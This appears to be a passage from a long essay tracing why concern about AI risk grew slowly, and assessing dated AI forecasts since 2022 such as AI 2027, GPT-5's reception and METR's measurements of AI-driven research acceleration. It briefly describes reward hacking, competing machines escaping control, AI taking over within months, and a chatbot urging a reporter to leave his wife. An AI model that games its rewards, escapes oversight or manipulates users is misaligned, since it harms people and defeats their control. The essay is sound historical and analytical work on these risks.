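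Spending is also an imperfect measure of how many people took the danger seriously. In 2017 rising cryptocurrency prices made some of MIRI's supporters rich, and they gave it more money, as *Timeline of AI safety* notes. In 2022 a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in about six months, then closed when the exchange went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the 2024 total, so its decisions alone could produce most of a year's rise or fall.

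The growth in spending after 2014 fits the claim that rhetoric had caused the delay. Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity", Russell had explained the danger without giving a date, and spending nearly doubled in 2015. But most of the new spending was at MIRI, the organisation with the closest ties to futurism, and among industry researchers who were starting to take part. Donors who had been waiting for a more respectable advocate would presumably have funded other groups first, though in 2015 there were few others to fund.

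### Was AI too weak to worry about?

A researcher in 2005 had good reason to work on something other than AI risk, whatever they thought of Kurzweil. Programs could not reliably recognise a dog in a photograph, and there were nearer problems to solve. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* includes a comment arguing that most machine-learning researchers never assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, because they weigh evidence conservatively and filter out possibilities that seem to have little support. If so, a calmer messenger would have made little difference to them until AI improved.

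The image-recognition results of 2012 are the first test. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that identified common objects with surprising accuracy. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction and stopped the bidding at $44 million so that they could work for Google.

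Companies responded to the new capability within months, but two years later the world was still spending less than $2 million a year to prevent a catastrophe. The results had persuaded companies that AI was valuable but not that it was dangerous. Selman recalled that progress in machine perception had changed many researchers' minds by 2015, which is consistent with this if people needed a few years to think through what the progress meant.

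Bill Gates is a rare example of someone who said beforehand what evidence would change his mind. Metz and colleagues report that he told OpenAI's leaders he would doubt large language models until one could do something that needed critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology test. Five months later, in August 2022, they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. He had doubted the models' abilities, though, and a person can accept that a model is good at biology without thinking it is dangerous.

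The response to ChatGPT's release that November is the best evidence for this explanation. Ministers who had never read Bostrom could now use a capable AI system themselves. Less than five months later, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

Stronger AI explains the behaviour of governments much better than that of the donors and researchers who were already paying attention. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows philanthropic spending on AI governance nearly tripling, from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year. Spending then grew by 79% to $18.4 million in 2023, a slower rate than the year before, even though the paper describes the work as having "exploded after ChatGPT". The AI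 Impacts surveys showed no change in the typical machine-learning researcher's estimate of the danger.

### A shortage of technical work

A doctoral student who trained neural networks and found *Superintelligence* entirely convincing in 2014 could still have done little about it. The main technical programme, MIRI's, consisted largely of mathematics about idealised reasoners, and AI Impacts describes it as placing little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A student who switched to it would have given up the methods that were getting results, and probably the jobs that went with them.

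"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published in June 2016, offered that student a way in. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophical concerns about AGI into a technical agenda. The paper set out five problems, using a cleaning robot as its example:

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the dirt.
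- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
- *Scalable oversight.* People have no time to check everything it does, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
- *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with its mop, but not by pushing a wet one into an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

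A student could build small versions of all five and publish the results without taking a view on superintelligence. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's donors and organisations, Campos and Schiff call this kind of research one of the main reasons AI safety entered mainstream academic work.

The timing gives less support to the paper's influence. Spending grew by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, and AI Impacts forecast 60% for 2017, so there was no sudden rise after the paper appeared in June 2016. Juric and colleagues also found that the number of papers rose from 2015. The explanation still holds if the change began with the open letter of January 2015, which had its own list of research priorities. But the letter also brought a calmer tone, famous signatures and Musk's $10 million, and any of these could account for its effect.

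Researchers then took up the technical problems much more readily than the argument behind them. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that no technical research agenda its authors knew of discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. One reason it gives is that computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. They were silent about privacy and unemployment too, and futurists did not create that habit. However, the omission is also consistent with a wish to avoid association with futurists, since researchers with that motive would also have written about cleaning robots and left out extinction.

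The shortage of technical problems also needs explaining. Programs had been exploiting badly chosen objectives for decades, and Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested research topics in 2010. An established AI researcher could have written something like "Concrete Problems" in 2006, though with less impressive programs to apply it to. Perhaps nobody did because the topic was embarrassing, in which case the stigma partly caused the shortage.

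### Careers and profits

In universities, young researchers depend on older colleagues for grants and posts, and could not expect to get either by studying how the world might end. In companies, a safety team costs money and may delay a product. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* cites the comparatively weak commercial incentive to invest in safety as a reason for philanthropists to fund it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The true figure may be higher because computing is expensive. By the time of this estimate, investors had put more than $18 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic.

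Companies also had reasons to keep quiet. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that DeepMind's researchers needed several layers of internal approval before submitting work to journals. The company believed it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI.

Money did bring researchers into the field. According to AI Impacts, grants from the Future of Life Institute set off the growth in small technical projects in 2016. That estimate rests partly on an assumption that grant-holders spent none of their money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016. It is still reasonable to think that many academics began this work when someone offered to pay for it. They may have been already worried but unable to afford to do the work, or they may have followed the funding.

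Profits explain much less about who worried first. People in industry were among the earliest to take the danger seriously, which would be surprising if commercial interest had been the main obstacle. DeepMind's founders discussed the danger in 2010. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered them more money but refused the conditions. Many of the academics on the 2009 AAAI panel were sceptical even though they had no product to sell.

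### What the futurists built

The case that futurist rhetoric helped begins with DeepMind. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke about building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, who was paying for the conference. Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and when he noticed a chessboard at a party in Thiel's house, he used it to start the conversation. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told Metz and colleagues. Thiel and his investment firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investors.

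That connection led to others. About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk, who said he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers to Mars. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute the $10 million that paid for the academic grants, and he helped found OpenAI. It therefore took only five years and a handful of people to get from the Singularity Summit to university research on AI safety.

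Jaan Tallinn was another of them. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). He also invested in DeepMind, though people sometimes exaggerate his role. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

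The futurist circle gave the field ideas as well as money. Campos and Schiff write that *Superintelligence* drew on more than a decade of mailing-list conversations with MIRI members. Researchers still use several terms that MIRI and Bostrom's institute emphasised, such as "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, and "corrigibility", an AI system's tendency to accept correction.

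Thiel's behaviour suggests that a bad reputation could even attract investors. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and stopped investing. Talk of superhuman machines could therefore appeal to an investor looking for something others had missed, even if it could put off a professor who wanted to impress colleagues.

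In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how the community then kept itself going. They trace the community to the early 2000s and focus on four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Each activity prepares people for the others, and members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the ideas with them.

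That explains how a small group could survive years of indifference from the rest of the field. But Ahmed and colleagues described people inside the community, so their study cannot show how many others the community put off. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes their finding that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, which outsiders would have lacked. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites scholars who complain that the field's members became too alike and other voices were excluded because of its ties to rationalism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, these researchers escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The forums, for example, had no formal peer review.

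The timing counts against the strongest version of the case. Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000 and Kurzweil's best-known book came out in 2005, yet in 2014 the field still had little more than two organisations. More than a decade of futurism had drawn in very few people, although some of them were rich or unusually determined.

The forecasts may not have been what drew people to the movement, either. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one participant asks Metz why Yudkowsky had founded a movement and Kurzweil had not, when Kurzweil's books sound much more like a religion. Kurzweil had more readers and more precise dates, but Yudkowsky had an argument that there was a problem to solve and an online community where people could work on it. If the argument and the community attracted recruits, the movement might have grown just as well without the dates.

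Some of the recruits worked on building AI, not only on safety. The first large investment to come out of the Singularity Summits went to DeepMind, a company that wanted to build AGI. Thiel, who backed it, had said at the 2009 Summit that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long. Anyone who thinks that companies are now building AI too fast has to count DeepMind, and perhaps OpenAI, among the bad effects of futurist rhetoric.

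The extent of that harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Campos and Schiff describe a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it sped up AI, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. The defence is weaker for Thiel's investment because there were few other people to ask for money in 2010.

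The futurists may well have discouraged many researchers and also recruited most of the field's first supporters. These effects were on different people, and nobody has measured the discouragement well enough to compare it with the recruitment.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

There is only one history to examine, and several possible causes changed at about the same time. The image-recognition results, the Singularity Institute's change of name, Bostrom's book, the open letter and Musk's donation all came between autumn 2012 and early 2015. The rhetoric became more moderate just as the technology improved, so either could explain a rise in attention in 2015. The improvement may also have caused some of the moderation, since people who can point to working programs have less need for dramatic predictions. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty when he compared nanotechnology with cryonics.

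Individual changes of mind are also hard to interpret. In 2023, more than a decade after his success with image recognition, Hinton resigned from Google and gave his growing concern about AI's dangers as the main reason. Language models had become much more capable by then, as the first explanation would predict. He was also leaving a company that sold AI, which fits the account based on careers and profits. And many respected colleagues were expressing the same concern, so he had less reason to fear sounding like a futurist.

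People's memories are not much help, because they are shaped by knowing what happened later. Hassabis said in a 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, that when DeepMind started in 2010 "almost nobody was working in AI, and everyone thought AI was a dead end". Thousands of people were working on AI in 2010, so he probably meant AGI, and he is likely right that many colleagues thought it a foolish goal. But a founder whose company succeeded has a reason to remember more doubters than there were. His account is also about the stigma of trying to build AGI, which had as much to do with the field's own broken promises as with Kurzweil's.

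Interviews with safety researchers have a different bias. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked them whether their community had made big mistakes, but the interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, after ChatGPT had made the early warnings look more reasonable. They also included only people who had joined the field, so a speech recognition researcher who heard Kurzweil speak in 2006 and dismissed him would not have been interviewed.

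### Evidence that would help

Documents from the time would be more reliable than memories. AAAI's panel must have produced emails, drafts and notes before its short 2009 report, and these might show whether members objected to the argument or to the people making it. Funding agencies keep reviewers' comments on rejected proposals. A historian who could read them could count how often reviewers called a proposal on advanced AI unscientific, premature or unworkable, and how often they mentioned futurists. The count would miss some of the effect because it would exclude proposals that nobody dared to submit.

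Comparing countries could also help show whether futurist rhetoric caused the slow response. The Singularity Summits and most of the mailing lists were American and in English. If AI researchers in Japan or China heard much less about the singularity before 2012 but ignored the risk just as completely, the rhetoric was probably not the main cause. The comparison would have to account for other differences, such as how freely researchers could criticise a technology their government was promoting.

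An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. Researchers could write a one-page warning about an obscure technology, since almost everyone now has an opinion about AI, and send different versions to several hundred scientists who review grants. The versions would vary in three ways:

- The writer is either a well-known futurist or a professor in the field.
- The warning either names a year or does not.
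- It either ends with five problems that a laboratory could start on or offers none.

This gives eight versions of the page, and each scientist would read one at random and decide whether to recommend a small grant. If rhetoric causes the delay, the futurist's name and the date should each reduce support, even when the argument is identical. If the lack of technical work matters more, the list of problems should raise support no matter who wrote the page. Another group could first watch a demonstration of the technology, to test whether a visible result makes the writer's identity irrelevant.

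Such an experiment would measure reactions to a single page, while AI researchers heard about the singularity for years from colleagues, newspapers and futurists. The participants would also be scientists who have seen one supposedly far-fetched technology arrive, and they may be more patient with the next warning than scientists were in 2005.

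## Dated forecasts since 2022

Kurzweil's readers had to wait ten years or more to check most of his dated predictions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both sellers of AI and people who fear it have made many predictions that anyone can check within months. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the press concluded that AI progress was slowing.

### The release of GPT-5

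OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations for GPT-5 by comparing it to a "PhD-level expert" in every topic and telling a podcaster that it made him feel "useless relative to the AI". Many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August. It led on standard tests, but it had technical faults, and OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back one of them, GPT-4o. OpenAI restored it, and Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. Many of these users disliked GPT-5's colder manner, which has little to do with how close AI is to matching human abilities.

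The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote that Altman had "wildly overpromised". In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he also noted that Gartner was now forecasting a "trough of disillusionment" for AI.

Whether GPT-5 was a disappointment depends on what it is compared with. Karpf argues in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that critics should judge it against what its promoters had promised. That is a fair test of Altman's credibility, and he did badly on it. But to find out how fast AI was improving, critics needed to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, which was two and a half years old. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that most critics instead compared it with rival models released in the previous few months.

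Better evidence was already available from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published two weeks after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that this length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was possible that year. The lack of it was a reason to move a very early forecast slightly later, but AI was still improving faster than before.

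### What the White House made of it

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his reasons with approval. Sacks wrote that people who warned about AI had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

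Sacks was right that the race was close, which counts against Bostrom's suggestion that one project could gain a decisive lead. But a close race does not show that people could control such systems, since several competing machines could escape control just as one could. His argument about take-off was premature, because the best-known forecast of a rapid take-off, "AI 2027", placed it in 2027, and its absence in August 2025 did not contradict that. Sacks did say that the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), while Krishnan's statement had no such qualification.

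Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would see less urgency in preparing for powerful AI. The launch probably made caution harder to defend in Washington, and the disappointment gave Trump administration officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. Trump's plan to win the AI race had come out in July, before GPT-5.

The journalist Garrison Lovely then asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance whether they had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had before, but still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI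 board member, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem.

Russell's reply is consistent with the argument he has made since 2014, which includes no date. The same reply works less well for people who had used short timelines to demand urgent action, because critics could reasonably hold them to those timelines. Lovely interviewed only people committed to the cause, so the interviews cannot show how many others lost interest after GPT-5.

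### The year after the disappointment

The disappointment did not predict later progress well. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, which may account for some of the improvement.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results. About half of his predictions had been too cautious.

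| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Programming tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
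| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematical problem in the table is the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations that describe fluid flow. According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd found that company leaders usually predicted advances a little too early.

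Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. He also misread small gains on hard tests. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and on the usual pattern of progress this is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd's comparison covers a short period in which AI improved unusually fast, so it does not show that early forecasts are generally better. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which gave him a reason to look for evidence of underestimation. But he included formal forecasts that he could not rewrite afterwards, and several of the misses were large. A reader in August 2025 who ignored the press and extended the trend in METR's measurements would have made a better forecast than most experts.

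### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story by five writers about how superintelligence might arrive. It was published on 3 April 2025, four months before GPT-5. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that trains AI to speed up its own research, and so adds dates to Good's feedback argument. Early in 2027 the company's programs take over coding, then the rest of AI research, and by the end of the year they are far more capable than people. In one ending, the company races ahead and its machines wipe out humanity, while in the other it slows down in time to keep control.

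Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because of a 2021 essay that described the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that anyone who overlooked the essay's date might mistake it for a slightly garbled history. Alexander helped write "AI 2027", but readers can check the 2021 essay for themselves. Vice President JD Vance read "AI 2027", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

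Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 only the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, yet there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive then. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors made this point in a footnote and added it to the introduction in November 2025. They should have put it there from the start, because people remember a title much better than a footnote.

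*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, lists past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The last row of the table uses the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

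| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In late 2025 and early 2026, several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some of the articles exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The critics who noticed were still right about the direction, because Kokotajlo had pushed his median back by more than two years. Far fewer people heard that in April he moved it to an earlier date, after AI had improved at programming faster than he expected.

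### How the scenario has scored

Kokotajlo's group has also publicly graded "AI 2027". In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a year of the story takes about 18 months. They had expected a score of 85% on one programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. They had expected the leading AI company to be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. They had also expected that company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most, so Sacks had been right on this point.

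Kurzweil had given his own predictions the benefit of the doubt, but Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a method that made theirs look worse. Nearly half of their numerical predictions concerned computing power, where they had done well. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average pace would have been 75%, but they grouped the predictions by subject so that computing counted only once.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The political predictions did worse than the technical ones. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that appears to have happened. The authors' largest error was about how important the public would consider AI. They now think they chose a poor survey to measure this, which may be true but is also a convenient explanation.

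In November 2026 their forecasts changed again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

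In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them thought an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. They reported this error themselves, but a model that has just been so wrong is a weak basis for a new date, even if it erred by being too cautious.

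The evidence behind the new date is also hard to check. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Several researchers who had not worked on "AI 2027" responded similarly. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up human researchers by much more. Progress also depends on computing power, whose growth rate has not doubled, and researchers have to wait for experiments to run. She estimates that they may be working ten times as fast, but calls this very uncertain. Paul Christiano, who helped write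 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

The press soon picked up the earlier dates. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the government technology news site Nextgov, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this is possible but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 is slightly less than even, and he recommends plans that would work whether or not it does. This advice is more useful than any of the dates, because someone who prepares only for 2027 may have no money or public support left in 2030.

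### A warning without a date

In September 2025, a month after the release of GPT-5, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than designing them line by line, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They are almost certain of this outcome but do not say when it would come. They compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

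The disappointment over GPT-5 had no bearing on this argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, so 2027 or 2030 passing without a catastrophe would not contradict their prediction. Yudkowsky knew from experience that dated forecasts can fail, having once expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010. But leaving out the date does not make the rest of the prediction reliable. The ice cube illustration works because people have watched ice melt many times, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. A reader could accept that training often produces unwanted goals and still doubt that the result would always be fatal.

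A prediction of human extinction is much harder to score than the forecast in "AI 2027", because nobody would be left to record that it had come true. Smaller predictions would be easier to score, such as how often training will give models goals that their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who ridicules others for expecting AGI as late as 2050 has in effect predicted that it will come much sooner, even without giving a date.

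### The sceptics' best case

Marcus has argued since 2022 that making language models bigger would not be enough to produce AGI. This claim has held up better than his critics admit. Todd attributes recent progress only partly to training on more text with more computing power. He also credits training models on problems by trial and error, giving them more time to reason, and writing software that lets them carry out long tasks. Marcus thought in 2025 that AGI might come in the next decade, and he never said it was impossible.

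Although Marcus was right about Altman's exaggerations, he was less reliable about what the technology could do. After GPT-5, he concluded that language models "won't lead the way" to AGI. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted breakthroughs in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Systems built around language models then solved many famous problems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger argument that does not depend on AI failing at anything. According to the summary of their paper "AI as Normal Technology" in Oman Observer's *How GPT-5 surprised me*, they expect the outside world to act as "a speed limit" on AI's effects. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until factories had reorganised around it, which took decades. Similarly, GPT-4 reportedly did better than 90% of candidates on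 the bar exam but could not replace a lawyer.

The economic evidence up to late 2026 mostly supports those who expected AI to change the economy slowly. Todd says that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. At the end of 2025 people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks, though this was more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted. An AI can prove a theorem overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis still has to train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes.

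These obstacles matter much less inside an AI company. If its programs write better programs, the company can use the new ones the next day without waiting for customers or regulators. METR's findings suggest that this has started to happen, though much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and AI may help less where success is harder to judge. Slow economic change is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment but a weaker reason to doubt the AI risk argument, because a dangerous system could emerge from a company's own research before most businesses had changed how they work.

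### What has changed since 2015

The argument over GPT-5 followed an old pattern. A company promised too much, its product disappointed people, and officials used the disappointment to dismiss a warning from other people. The main difference from the 2000–2015 period is how some forecasters now work.

Forecasters since 2022 are more likely than earlier ones to publish probabilities. Bostrom and a few others did this earlier, but Kurzweil mostly gave single years. Recent forecasters also check their results more often, and outsiders help. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. An independent volunteer keeps a page for each prediction in "AI 2027", with evidence on both sides (*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*). In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions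 about AI, then scored them five months early after mathematical results had cast doubt on one (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

Forecasters also publish and explain their revisions. Good's dates moved later during the 1960s, while Kokotajlo's moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Careful forecasters should revise this way, even though it can look indecisive. If they already expect that next year they will lower their odds of AGI arriving by 2030, they should lower them now, so revisions to those odds should not be predictable.

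But few people outside the field read these records. Sacks did not mention any scores or probabilities when he declared the warnings wrong. The newspapers that covered Kokotajlo's revision confused two kinds of date.

Since August 2026, Kokotajlo's group has assumed in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The month before, it had proposed that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments agree, superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, and anyone who has forgotten the assumption will count that as another failed prediction.

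## Warnings from companies that sell AI

Since 2022, companies that sell AI have made many of the boldest promises about it and issued some of the gravest warnings. In February 2023 Sam Altman, whose company had just begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions, called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Three months later he and the heads of other leading AI companies signed the statement on the risk of extinction. In gene therapy, by contrast, developers promised cures and a separate group, Orkin and Motulsky's panel, complained of overselling.

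An AI company can test a model months before anyone else sees it, so it may know of dangers that outsiders cannot. This makes its warnings better informed than a futurist's, but they are harder to take at face value because the company has customers and investors to impress.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

Critics think that when AI companies call their products dangerous, they are also telling people how capable those products are.

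Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what a technology can do but predicts harm instead of benefit. Vice applied the term to predictions of AI doom. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites Vinsel for the point that critics, like developers, describe AI systems in magical or superhuman terms. Someone who warns that a chatbot will soon manipulate whole electorates is also claiming that it is extremely persuasive, and its maker may welcome that claim.

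Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, examined how this worked for ChatGPT. The study covers the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis finds four themes that kept the excitement going:

- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the programs only predicted likely text.
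- Journalists and users panicked over eerie conversations, such as one in which Microsoft's chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife.
- Newspapers described competition between companies as a battle.
- Prominent figures described AI as either a salvation or an apocalypse.

Bareis also notes that none of the companies that warned of catastrophe stopped developing AI.

The study is good evidence that talk of danger was part of the excitement, but much weaker evidence about motives. Bareis writes that people who create hype do not care whether their claims are true, but nobody can establish that from their public statements. The 17 figures also include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who were not running AI companies. The companies may have kept developing AI because their warnings were insincere, or because each expected to lose its customers if it alone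 stopped. Hinton gave the second explanation in one of the articles Bareis quotes, saying that Google could not simply let Microsoft's chatbot take over from its search engine.

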